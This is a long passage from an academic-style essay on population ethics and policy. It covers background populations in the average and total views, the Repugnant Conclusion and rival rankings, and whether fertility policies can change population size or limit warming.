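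Tarsney and Thomas prove similar theorems for several egalitarian views, which come to rank options as prioritarian views do. Which prioritarian view each one matches can depend on both the average and the distribution of well-being in the background population.

### How large is the real background?

About 100 billion humans have already lived, which is a fairly small background population for a decision about humanity's long-term future. Tarsney and Thomas get a much larger one by including animals. They assume that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago and that a tenth died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Counting all vertebrates, they estimate at least 5 × 10²⁰ over the last 500 million years. By comparison, a population of 10 billion people, each living for a century, would add up to 10¹⁷ people over the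 next billion years.

The 2022 preprint illustrates the effect of such numbers with a government that can either raise the well-being of 10 billion people from 1 to 1.5 or reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives at level 2. The initial risk is one half, and the background average is zero. The table gives the reduction in risk that makes the two options equally good if the goal is to maximise expected average well-being. The second row applies the preprint's formula to past humans alone.

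| Size of the background population | Reduction in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 |
| 10¹¹ (roughly all past humans) | 1 in 84 |
| 10¹³ | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 40 million |

A critical-level view with the level at zero, which here is the total view, also gives 1 in 40 million. The average view therefore matches it closely only when the background population is much larger than the future population at stake. But counting past humans alone makes the average view give the catastrophe about twenty times as much weight as it would with no background population.

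One could object that a mouse should not count as much as a person. Tarsney and Thomas reply that discounting animals seems to conflict with impartiality and would still leave a large background population. If each mammal counted as a fiftieth of a person, the background would be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ people. Treating all the mammals as mice and weighting them by lifespan and cortical neurons would still leave the equivalent of about 10¹³ people. That is a thousand times the number of people now alive, but only a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁷ future people in the example.

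Including animals also changes the background average. Tarsney and Thomas think that small wild animals have an average lifetime well-being close to zero, and perhaps negative, because most of them die young. With animals in the background, the average view may resemble the total view, or a critical-level view with a slightly negative level. With humans alone, the background average is probably higher, and the average view would count many mildly good lives as making the world worse. Two supporters of the average view who agree about every effect of a policy on people could therefore still disagree about the policy if only one of them includes animals in the average.

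Life elsewhere could make the background population even larger. The universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humans could ever reach, so if life is common, we could never influence nearly all of it. Tarsney and Thomas call this possibility entirely speculative. They also point out that alien civilisations might be very happy or very miserable, so the average view's critical level would be unknown.

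### Why should ancient lives matter?

Many people think it absurd that how well past people lived could bear on a decision made today. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it its usual form by pointing out that, on the average view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Policy choices depend on past lives in the same way. In the example with 100 billion past lives, the larger population is better on the average view only if those lives averaged below 50. If historians discovered that they averaged 60, the average over history would be 66.7 with the smaller population and 65 with the larger one, so the view would recommend the smaller population instead.

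The 2022 preprint describes an even odder case, in which everyone in our galaxy accepts the average view and the inhabitants of Andromeda accept the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof. This would bring the background average close to zero, so we would start acting as if we accepted the total view, even though nothing in our own galaxy had changed.

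A supporter of the average view could average only over people whom her choices can still affect. But then the past no longer brings her closer to the total view, and in the first example she again prefers 50 billion people at level 80. Tarsney and Thomas think it is hard to explain why she should improve the average for the period after her decision if doing so makes history as a whole worse. They add that much of the future would still be in the background, since most decisions barely change how many wild animals, or even people, will live at each level of well-being over the next century.

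Ignoring the past can also lead people with the same values to work against each other. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, Ann and Bob both want to maximize average welfare. Ann first creates either a person at level 0, who dies before Bob chooses, or a person at level −1, who lives on afterwards. Bob then creates either three people at level 5 or one person at level 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to include that life, so he creates the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, for an average of 3.75.

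The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed a different solution, which is to add up the average well-being of each generation. The Egyptians then have no effect on the value of a child born today. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply that the objection still applies within a generation. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider how well off the Egyptians of her day were, though she could not know they existed.

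Grill's view can also favour a change that harms everyone. Suppose two people are born in the first period, with well-being 21 and 31, and one in the second, with well-being 11. The averages for the two periods are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Suppose instead that the person at 21 is born in the second period and all three people lose 1 unit of well-being. The first period's average rises to 30 and the second's to 15, so the sum rises to 45 although everyone is worse off.

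Tarsney and colleagues note that the average version of the climate model in the previous section is closely related to Grill's view. This problem cannot arise in that model, which takes population as given, but it could arise in one where policy affected when people were born.

The simplest way to make ancient lives irrelevant is to accept separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice do not change how its outcomes rank. Together with some standard assumptions, separability rules out the average view and leaves a family that includes the total, critical-level and prioritarian views. Anyone persuaded by the objection that ancient lives should be irrelevant therefore has a reason to give up the average view, so the objection does not restore the conflict between the average and total views. Separability does not settle how good a life must be before adding it improves the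 world, which is the main point on which the total and critical-level views disagree.

### Variable-value views at real population sizes

Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views whose weight for population size, *g*, has a ceiling also approach a critical-level view, with the level at the background average, as the background population grows. They cannot say in general how large the background must be, because *g* can stay nearly linear up to any size before it bends. With Ng's formula and *k* at 0.9, *g* is almost at its ceiling by a hundred people, so in the real world the view is practically the average view. Other versions may stay close to the total view for trillions of lives.

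For decisions that add relatively few people, we can work out where a given version falls between the total and average views. Let *c* be average well-being over all of history, and let ε be the percentage by which *g* rises when the population grows by 1 per cent. Adding a life then improves the world if its well-being is above (1 − ε)*c*. This critical level is zero when ε is 1, as on the total view, and *c* when ε is 0, as on the average view.

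Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, assume that adding a professor in a rich country does not make the world worse. They place the professor's well-being at the 97.5th percentile of people alive today. They also expect a long and prosperous future, so average well-being over history may be far above the professor's. In one version, *g*(*n*) = *n*^α, which makes ε equal to α at every population size. Then α must be at least 0.67 if the average over history is three times the professor's well-being, and at least 0.80 if it is five times.

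When α is as high as 0.67, about 32 million people at level 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at level 100. On the total view, just over 1 million would be enough. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that variable-value and total views will typically recommend the same policies when a policy affects a small part of history's total population. The exception is a variable-value view on which new births are so bad that even the professor's life makes the world worse.

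This probably overstates the agreement. If α is 0.67 and average well-being is three times the professor's, the critical level equals the professor's well-being. Adding anyone worse off than the professor then makes the world worse, and nearly everyone alive today is worse off than the professor. Adding someone with a fifth of the professor's well-being would improve the world only if α were above 0.93. Variable-value views therefore come close to the total view on ordinary births only if we begin from a judgement about ordinary lives.

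Two histories are easier to compare when the one with more people also has higher average welfare. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Tarsney and Thomas point out that every variable-value view of this form ranks the larger history as at least as good if its average is positive. Preventing a catastrophe that would cut short a future better than the past produces such a history, provided that losses to people now alive do not cancel the gain in the average.

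## Whether any theory fit for policy avoids the Repugnant Conclusion

A background population can bring the average view close to the total view and can also make it imply the Repugnant Conclusion. This affects how we should judge the measures of value that analysts already use. Budolfson and Spears point out that the climate model DICE and its regional version RICE are both used to find the policy that maximises total well-being. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics*, climate researchers default to the total view and seldom discuss the choice between it and the average view. If implying the Repugnant Conclusion makes a theory unfit for use, these models need a different measure of value. But if every serious theory implies it, analysts can't use it as a reason to reject the total view in particular.

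### Adding barely good lives to a background population

Suppose 10,000 people live at level 0. A government can add 10 people at level 100, 10,000 people at level 1, or those same 10,000 people at level 1 plus 10 others who suffer terribly, at level minus 100.

| | 10 at level 100 | 10,000 at level 1 | 10,000 at level 1 and 10 at level −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
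| Total well-being added | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

On the average view, the 10 excellent lives would be better if nobody else existed. Here the 10,000 barely good lives are better, because 10 people are too few to noticeably raise an average that includes 10,000 others. They would be better even with the 10 terrible lives added, which makes this a case of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

Bill Anglin noticed in 1977 that the average view sometimes favours barely good lives in this way. Spears and Budolfson argue that later writers missed the importance of such cases because they defined the Repugnant Conclusion as a comparison between two populations with no members in common. Under their own sufficient condition, a theory implies the conclusion if, for any number of lives of any very high quality and any small positive level of well-being, adding some number of lives at that low level to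 some background population is better than adding the excellent lives to it. The background population consists of the people who exist whichever lives are added, and it may be empty.

The average view sometimes implies a repugnant choice that the total view avoids. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten people live at level minus 10, and the choice is between adding 10 people at level 9 and adding 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit each. Adding the good lives raises the average to minus 0.5, while adding the nearly empty ones raises it to about minus 0.01, because the total is averaged over many more people. The average view therefore favors the nearly empty lives. The total view favors the good lives, which add 90 units rather than 0.01.

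Spears and Budolfson count these cases because every real decision has a background. The economist Partha Dasgupta called choices without one "Genesis problems", fit for God but not for us. They also think a background is irrelevant to what people find repugnant. If choosing drab lives over flourishing ones is repugnant, it should not become acceptable because other people lived long ago.

### How the proof works

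The proof relies on Convergence in Equivalence, the principle that a group added in large enough numbers determines how well off the whole population is. The following steps illustrate the principle, using average well-being as the measure. As before, an excellent group has 10 people at level 100, a terrible group has 10 people at level minus 100, and a barely good life is at level 1.

1. Choose a background of people at level 0.2, so large that the excellent group hardly affects the average. With 5,000 people in the background, adding the excellent group gives an average just below 0.4.
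2. Add the terrible group instead, with enough barely good lives to swamp both it and the background. With 21,000 barely good lives, the average is just above 0.8.
3. Compare the results as if everyone in each population were equally well off. Adding the terrible group and the barely good lives is better than having 26,010 people at level 0.8, and adding the excellent group is worse than having 5,010 people at level 0.4.
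4. If everyone has a good life, an equal population that is both larger and better off than another is better. So 26,010 people at 0.8 are better than 5,010 at 0.4, and by transitivity it is better to add the terrible group and the barely good lives.

The same steps work for any excellent group and any terrible group, given a large enough background and enough barely good lives. For views that give extra weight to the worse off, we replace the average with the equally distributed equivalent. The proof therefore covers the total, average and variable-value views, along with their prioritarian and egalitarian versions.

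Critical-level views reject the fourth step. With the critical level at 5, every life at 0.8 counts as a loss, so 26,010 of them are worse than 5,010 lives at 0.4. In their main text, Budolfson and Spears list critical-level views among those that imply the conclusion, but they add in a note that the proof applies to such a view only if we relabel its critical level as zero. The result then concerns lives just above the critical level, which may be quite good. On the original scale, the critical-level view avoids the conclusion, with or without a background.

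### Arrhenius's weaker requirement

We may choose the background to suit the excellent lives when meeting Budolfson and Spears's condition. A theory avoids the condition only if there is some group of excellent lives that is at least as good to add as any number of barely good lives, whatever the background. Spears and Budolfson note that Arrhenius had already formulated an equivalent principle, the Strong Quality Addition Principle.

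One can reply that this requires too much of a theory. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) uses a weaker requirement, the Weak Quality Addition Condition. Roughly, it requires that for any background there is some group of excellent lives such that adding them is at least as good as adding a certain number of suffering lives plus any number of lives barely worth living. The excellent lives may now depend on the background.

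The average view meets this weaker requirement, but the total view does not. If the background is 10,000 people at level 0, adding 102 people at level 100 raises the average to about 1.01. Adding people at level 1 can never match that, because it can't raise the average above 1. On the total view, enough barely good lives outweigh any excellent group, whatever the background. The argument from background populations therefore leaves a difference between the two views, even though both sometimes rank barely good lives above excellent ones.

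Arrhenius's requirement seems closer to a government's situation, since a government cannot choose the past. But a government also cannot choose an excellent group of unlimited size. If 100 billion past humans averaged level 20, the average view would never rank adding people at level 1 above adding people at level 100. If the past population is instead Tarsney and Thomas's 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals, with an average well-being of zero, the average view would rank adding just over a trillion lives at level 1 above adding ten billion at level 100, almost exactly as the total view does. An excellent group would then need about 7 × 10¹⁵ people to rank above any number of lives at level 1.

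In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, the economist Norihito Sakamoto doubts that the version with a background is counterintuitive, and points out that many acceptable rankings reject the principles about good and bad lives on which the proof relies. A supporter of the average view might add that the background matters on her view, because the value of an extra life depends on how well off everyone else is. This is consistent, but it is less convincing as a defence of the original intuition. That intuition was that a mass of drab lives is a poor substitute for excellent ones, regardless of the background.

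### Views that escape, and their costs

Spears and Budolfson give a further version of the conclusion for theories that the first proof does not cover. In this Extended Very Repugnant Conclusion, it is better to create terrible lives than excellent ones if enough other people then get one tiny benefit each. For example, creating 10 people at level minus 100 instead of 10 at level 100 lowers total well-being by 2,000 units, but a gain of 0.01 for each of 300,000 existing people raises it by 3,000. Both options add the same number of people, so critical-level views rank them the same way as the total view does.

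Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, implies the extended version even more easily. If someone already lives at level minus 200, maximin gives more weight to raising her to minus 199.99 than to whether ten newcomers live in bliss or agony. Spears and Budolfson prove that every theory that meets some basic conditions and has a weak preference for equality implies the extended version. They infer that this implication cannot be a reason to reject a theory. But the extended version is mostly about adding up tiny benefits, which is a problem even when policy does not change the size of the population. Someone could reluctantly accept the extended version for that reason and still think that favouring huge numbers of drab lives is a separate fault in a theory.

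Views that escape the first proof have problems of their own. A critical-level view with the level at 5 ranks 10 people at level 3 above 1,000 people at level 4, though all these lives are good and the larger group is better off. Rank-based views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by limiting how much value extra people can add. Pivato, in *Rank-additive Population Axiology*, finds this strategy in Sider's theory, which Sider himself recognised has anti-egalitarian results. Asheim and Zuber's view favours the worse off, but it also limits the value extra people can add. If each person's weight is 0.9 times that of the next worse-off person, the weights of any number of people add up to less than ten times the largest weight, so one person at level 100 is better than any number of people at level 9. This result is less extreme if the weights decline more slowly.

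Lexical views hold that some goods matter more than any amount of lesser goods. They can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by putting the best things in life, such as great art, in the higher category. Budolfson and Spears imagine one person who enjoys some opera while everyone else has plenty of Muzak and potatoes. A simple lexical view would let her have another minute of opera even if that left everyone else with nothing but severe intestinal pain. A lexical view could avoid this result by also giving priority to preventing extreme suffering.

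Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, defends related views, called minimalist, on which value consists only in reducing problems such as suffering or frustrated desires. On these views, happiness has no independent value that could make up for someone else's suffering. Creating happy people therefore cannot justify creating miserable ones, which rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

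Ajantaival accepts that minimalist views imply extended versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. If enough mild suffering can outweigh extreme suffering, then creating terrible lives can be an improvement when it slightly reduces the suffering of enough other people. He thinks this is less repugnant than creating the same terrible lives to make happy people a little happier. Views on which goods can offset suffering also allow the claim that a life full of unbearable suffering is good because it contains enough bliss, and the minimalist version does not require that claim. A lexical minimalist would refuse to add any unbearable suffering for mild improvements, but would have to accept unlimited bearable suffering to prevent one unbearable episode.

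In this comparison, Ajantaival does not count the failure to create excellent lives as repugnant. He asks us to imagine happy people who are completely isolated, and suggests that little is lost if they never exist. But many people find Parfit's example troubling because the excellent lives are lost. On a minimalist view, a world full of excellent lives is no better than an empty one, and it is worse if those lives contain any suffering. Parfit's objection about the painless destruction of all life applies here, and few governments would accept a theory with that result.

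### A ranking that avoids both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions

Sakamoto constructs a ranking that avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion without limiting population size. It treats everyone alike and varies smoothly with people's well-being. Raising one person's well-being never makes an outcome rank lower, and neither does moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

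The value of a population is the sum of two parts. The first increases with total well-being but never passes a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's well-being, which we get by multiplying the *n* levels together and taking the *n*th root. If anyone's well-being is zero or negative, the second part is zero.

For a simple version, let *S* be total well-being and let the first part be 10*S*/(10 + *S*) when *S* is positive. A thousand people at level 100 then have a value of about 110, with almost 10 from their total and 100 from their geometric mean. People at level 1 have a geometric mean of 1, so their value stays below 11 and no number of them can outweigh the thousand. The ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion because adding bad lives lowers the first part and sets the second to zero, while adding good lives raises the first part and cannot push the second below zero.

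But adding a single neutral life can greatly reduce the value of an otherwise excellent world. A trillion people at level 100 have a value of about 110, and adding one person at level 0 reduces it to just under 10. A world of a thousand people at level 1 has a value of 10.9, so it ranks above the world with the trillion excellent lives and the neutral one. If the extra person is at one millionth of a unit instead of zero, the value hardly changes. Sakamoto gives a similar example of a "galactic utopia" and calls such results unacceptable.

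This ranking violates one of Arrhenius's six conditions, Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, under which enough excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life. Under the ranking, no number of extra excellent lives makes up for the bad one if the population is large and happy. The ranking also cannot compare populations of the same size by total well-being alone. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* cites an earlier theorem that, given a mild further condition, no ranking that compares them this way can avoid both conclusions.

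The ranking has an even more serious problem as a guide to policy. Some people in the past have surely had lives at or below zero, so the geometric part is zero for every history that a government could bring about. That leaves only the first part, which increases with total well-being, so the simple version ranks the options in every real decision exactly as the total view does. Given a realistic background population, it therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

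Sakamoto's second ranking gives absolute priority to avoiding bad lives, so adding one slightly bad life to a happy world makes it worse even if everyone else gains enormously. He also proves that the impossibility returns under two slightly stronger requirements. The first is that, for every level of well-being, some population is so good that no number of lives at that level would be better. The second is that adding the better of two groups to a population is never worse than adding the other. No ranking can meet both requirements if it also meets standard conditions on efficiency, equality and continuity and counts at least one possible addition as neutral. Sakamoto thinks the choice is between critical-level views, which violate the first requirement, and rank-based views, which violate the second.

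### The 2021 statement by 29 researchers

The joint statement by Zuber and colleagues is partly a response to decades of such theorems. Its signatories include Tännsjö, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and Ng, Asheim and Zuber, who had developed theories that avoid it. They agree on three claims:

1. A theory may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
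3. Other properties of theories matter too, and may prove decisive.

The statement takes no position on the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view or any population policy. It leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour, and whether the conclusion and the idea of a life worth living are well defined. Someone who thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is a serious objection to the total view could therefore sign it, as long as she does not think the objection is decisive.

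The signatories disagree about why the three claims are true. Some think the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is unreliable, for several possible reasons:

- People can't grasp very large numbers, and they fail to see how many small amounts of value add up.
- They may imagine themselves as members of each population and prefer the one in which they would be better off.
- They may take a life barely worth living to be a bad life.

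Difficulty grasping large numbers cannot fully explain why people find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant. Sakamoto introduces the problem by comparing 10 people at level 10, a decent life, with 101 people at level 1, who barely survive in poverty. On the total view, the second population is better because its welfare adds up to 101 rather than 100. Someone who objects to this ranking is not confused by billions of lives, though she may still be underestimating the value of a life at level 1.

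Other signatories read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, because the conditions that lead to it may be more certain than the intuition against it. Some appeal to background populations. Others argue that we cannot judge the conclusion without first setting a standard for a life worth living, or that, on a person-affecting view, there may be no reason to prefer A when A and Z contain different people and nobody in Z could have had a better life. The statement also quotes a late essay in which Parfit admitted that an implausible conclusion is not enough reason to reject a strong argument, although he still hoped to avoid this one.

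A list of signatures is weak evidence about value, especially when the signatories reject some of one another's reasons. It is better evidence that specialists with rival theories do not automatically reject a theory for implying the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Consequences for policy

If Spears and Budolfson are right, an analyst need not replace the total view in a climate model just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, since the average view would imply it too. The impossibility theorems would also be less of an obstacle, because the total view meets all of Arrhenius's conditions except avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The analyst could apply the total view to populations of any size, without the bounded domain that Arrhenius and colleagues propose.

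This would not show that the total view is right. Its supporters would still need to defend it on other grounds, such as the claim that adding good lives never makes things worse. Spears and Budolfson think critical-level or rank-discounted views might be best. Their argument also would not change what any view recommends. In the climate model with a fixed population path, the total and average versions would each give the same carbon prices as before, and an official would still have to choose between them.

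If the argument fails, perhaps because Arrhenius's weaker requirement is the right one, the total view has a fault that the average view lacks. A government could count this against the total view and still use it, since the average view has other faults, including the Sadistic Conclusion. It might also reasonably give the fault more weight in some decisions than in others. For a housing subsidy or an ordinary carbon price, the fault concerns populations that the policy could never produce. The objection would be stronger against using the total view to plan for vast numbers of future people or digital minds, if the largest feasible population would have lives barely worth living and no other use of the same resources would produce more total well-being.

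## Policies that aim to change the birth rate

Budolfson and Spears argue that governments have little effect on how many people live, because even policies designed to raise or lower the birth rate change the population only slightly or slowly. If they are right, the value of extra lives would hardly matter to a government's decisions. They had climate policy in mind, and their argument is much stronger over thirty years than over three hundred.

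### Population momentum

Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman at which each generation is as large as the one before, about 2.1 where few people die young. A population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls to this level, an effect demographers call population momentum. Suppose a country has 10 million old people, 20 million people of childbearing age and 40 million children, and from now on each generation only replaces itself. When today's children are parents, there will be 20 million old people, 40 million parents and 40 million children, so the population will have grown from 70 million to 100 million. A generation later it will reach 120 million and stop growing.

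The world as a whole is also young. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the growth it expects by 2054, to momentum.

Budolfson and Spears consider what would have happened if fertility and mortality had gone to replacement levels everywhere at once, which is faster than any real policy could work. The world would have about 9 billion people in 2050, instead of the 10 billion the UN projects. Emissions change roughly in proportion to population, so they would be about 10 per cent lower, but many climate scientists think they should be close to zero by then. In an earlier article, *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy* (2021), they put the same population path into the climate model DICE and found that, without stronger climate policy, peak warming would fall only from 7.1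 to 6.4 degrees.

Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?*, are more hopeful about lower fertility. In their model of Nigeria, moving from the UN's medium fertility projection to its low one reduces yearly emissions by 10 per cent by 2055. By 2100, yearly emissions are 35 per cent lower and income per head is 15 per cent higher. Budolfson and colleagues reply that this estimate can be correct and still mislead, because warming depends on all the carbon ever emitted. If the world's yearly emissions in 2100 are a tenth of today's, a 35 per cent cut that year equals only 3.5 per cent of today's yearly emissions.

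The December 2025 version of their paper compares a shrinking world population with one that stabilises above today's level. By 2200 the two populations differ by billions of people, but the difference in global temperature is less than a tenth of a degree, even if emissions continue for another century. If people learn to remove carbon from the air on a large scale, the planet might even be cooler with the larger population, since the cost could be spread over more people.

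This is good evidence that lowering the birth rate is a poor way to limit warming, but it does not show that the value of population is irrelevant. A 10 per cent cut in emissions is small compared with the cuts needed to limit warming, but on the total view a billion fewer people is a very large loss. Supporters of the total view and of the average view can both reject the policy because it achieves so little for the climate. They might well disagree about a policy that reduced the population and also did a lot of good.

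Population size in the coming decades is also less certain than it seemed. Budolfson and Spears's 2021 article used UN projections from 2017, which put the population at 11.2 billion in 2100, with only a 10 per cent chance of fewer than 10.1 billion. The 2024 edition projects 10.2 billion in 2100, after a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the peak will be earlier and lower. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reported a projection that world fertility would not drop below 2.1 until around 2050. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and found downward trends in 219, none of which was levelling off. Their model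 projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026).

That is about the number of people Budolfson and Spears's momentum path gave for 2060, and they thought no foreseeable government programme could achieve it. If the new model is right, it will happen without one. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life lowers fertility by making a third child expensive and childlessness easy. So population size may vary more than the older projections suggested, even if governments have little control over it.

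### Attempts to lower the birth rate

Budolfson and Spears think high birth rates mostly reflect what people want. They compared surveys from sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia since 2000 and found that where married women name a higher ideal number of children, women also have more children, almost one for one. If women already have about as many children as they want, better access to contraception will not lower the birth rate much. Even an unplanned birth may change only the timing of births, because the mother can have fewer children later.

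The surveys are weaker evidence than they look, because the same pattern would appear if every woman had one more child than she wanted, and because some women may adjust their stated ideal to the family they already have. The demographers John Bongaarts and Brian O'Neill count 32 million unplanned births a year, close to a quarter of all births at present rates. They think family planning could substantially slow population growth, but other demographers are split on how well it works. Van Dalen and Henkens (2021) surveyed 220 demographers, most of them in Europe, for *Population and Climate Change*. They found that 31 per cent agreed that family planning policies in developing countries are by and large effective, and 30 per cent disagreed. Among those who said they knew a lot about fertility, 42 per cent agreed and 31 per cent disagreed.

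China's one-child policy, introduced in 1980, was an extreme attempt to lower births, and demographers still dispute how much it achieved. In 2018 the journal *Demography* published three critical responses to an article that put the effect at half a birth per woman. Many critics attribute most of the decline in fertility to social and economic changes like those in other developing countries. They can cite the steep fall in Chinese fertility during the 1970s, from about six births per woman, before the policy began.

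However, the government contributed to that earlier decline too. Its "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign pressed rural women to marry no earlier than 23 and men no earlier than 25, to leave at least four years between births, and to stop at two or three children. Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues estimated the campaign's effect using differences in when provinces began it. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) reports their finding that the campaign reduced fertility by almost one birth per woman, about 31 per cent of the decline before 1980, and prevented about 18 million births. It also led to about 180,000 additional missing girls, as some parents who wanted sons neglected or possibly killed their daughters.

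A government willing to impose severe penalties can change the birth rate considerably. Budolfson and Spears leave such policies out because nobody in the climate debate would seriously defend them. They also warn that when rich countries have encouraged poor ones to slow population growth voluntarily, some governments have used coercion to meet population targets. Their claim that policy can do little to change population is thus partly a moral claim about which policies are acceptable.

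### Payments, leave and childcare

Many governments now want more births. The number of countries with policies to raise fertility rose from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015, according to Weil's *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2024).

Annual birth rates can make these policies look more successful than they are. Suppose that over ten years a programme of payments gradually leads couples to have their children one year earlier than they had planned. Eleven years' worth of births then take place in ten years, so the annual birth rate is 10 per cent higher during that time, even though no couple has an extra child.

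*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) measures fertility by counting the children that women born in a given year have over their whole lives. By this measure, fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 countries, and no later cohort in any of them has returned to 2.1. Romania once banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, which briefly raised annual births but had no effect on lifetime fertility. Geruso and Spears conclude that no policy to raise births, and no broader social change, has permanently brought a low birth rate back to replacement.

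Most of the decline in birth rates comes from parents having smaller families. Childlessness accounts for only 37 per cent of the decline between women born in 1956 and those born in 1976 in the countries with the best data, and for 9 per cent of the differences between Indian districts. A policy that only helped more people become parents would leave most of the decline in place.

A policy can raise the birth rate without bringing it close to replacement level. The magazine Reason cites a 2017 review that associated an extra 1 per cent of GDP spent on childcare and early education with 0.2 more children per woman. It also quotes a warning that such estimates may be too high, because studies that find no effect are more likely to stay unpublished. In the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is about $250 billion a year. If spending that much raised the birth rate from 1.6 to 1.8 children per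 woman, there would be about 450,000 more births a year than the present 3.6 million, at a cost of over $550,000 per additional birth.

Claudia Goldin's *Downside of Fertility* notes that such policies can benefit children and their parents even without increasing the number of children. If those benefits are worth $250 billion, they cover the programme's cost and a government can ignore the value of the extra lives. But if they are worth only $150 billion, the government is paying the other $100 billion for 450,000 additional people, or about $220,000 each. It then has to decide whether adding a person is worth that much, counting both her own life and her effects on others.

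### Small effects over many generations

An extra 0.2 births per woman would hardly change the world's population by 2050, but the effect would accumulate if the increase lasted. At 1.6 births per woman, each generation is about 0.76 times as large as the last (1.6 divided by the replacement rate of 2.1). After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a generation is about 7 per cent of the original size. The table starts with a generation of 4 billion, about the number of people born in thirty years at present rates.

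| Births per woman | Each generation compared with the last | Size after ten generations | People born over the ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3% | 10 billion |
| 1.6 | 0.76 | 7% | 12 billion |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 21% | 19 billion |
| 2.1 | 1 | 100% | 40 billion |

Raising the rate from 1.6 to 1.8 children per woman adds about 7 billion people over the whole period and makes the tenth new generation more than three times as large. If only one generation had 1.8 and all later ones went back to 1.6, each later generation would still be 12.5 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

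The birth rate is unlikely to stay constant for 300 years, but more detailed projections are also very sensitive to it. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In his central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls to about 4.2 billion. Across four scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The largest is about 16 times the smallest, compared with only 1.6 times in 2100.

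The scenarios with 1 billion people assume rapid development and good education, while the one with 15 billion assumes slow development. If people would be better off in the smaller population, the choice between them is a real version of Parfit's A and B. On the total view, the larger population in 2300 would be better unless people in the smaller one were more than fifteen times as well off, measured from the point where life is neutral. Governments influence development in many ways, so a policy could affect which of these futures comes about without aiming to change the birth rate.

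Budolfson and Spears's 2021 article sets aside the very long term, and it allows that population axiology may matter more for development policy than for climate policy. AEI's *the global fertility crisis is worse than you think* quotes Spears and co-authors as writing in 2024 that momentum limits how far population can change in the next few decades, but that depopulation in the 22nd century and beyond could be as fast as the population explosion of the last 200 years. The deflationary response therefore works as an argument against fertility reduction as a climate policy, but it does not cover fertility policy in general.

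### Should governments try to prevent depopulation?

In their book *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Michael Geruso argued for avoiding depopulation, which Spears defines in an interview with Life & Letters (2025) as a decline in which the world's population gets smaller generation after generation. He says this would happen if the whole world had the current American birth rate of 1.6, not only if it had one as low as South Korea's 0.7. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Population Growth* shows that groups with large families won't reverse the decline by becoming a larger share of the population if their own fertility also falls below replacement, as the evidence suggests it may.

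Many arguments on both sides are about how well people will live, so they matter whatever one thinks about the value of extra lives. Budolfson and colleagues expect a larger population to raise living standards in the long run, mainly because more people produce more ideas that everyone can use. In *With a Whimper* (2023), Spears and Geruso add that a small population may not survive a disaster that a larger one could.

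The economist John Quiggin is not worried about population decline. In *If something can't go on forever, it will stop* (2025), he cites the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's estimate that civilisation needs about 100 million people. Quiggin suggests that the population will not get close to that level for another thousand years or so, and that our descendants can deal with the problem. His date assumes a fairly high birth rate. If the population starts at 10 billion and a generation lasts thirty years, the decline would take a thousand years at about 1.83 children per woman, but only about 500 years at 1.6.

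Five centuries is still a long time to act, but acting might be hard. Population momentum can also prolong a decline. After a long period of low fertility there are fewer children than parents, so the population keeps shrinking for decades even if the birth rate returns to replacement. If the 24 countries studied by Geruso and Spears are a guide, it may not return. But none of those countries was trying to save civilisation, and they are not 24 independent tests, because they all went through much the same social changes within a few decades.

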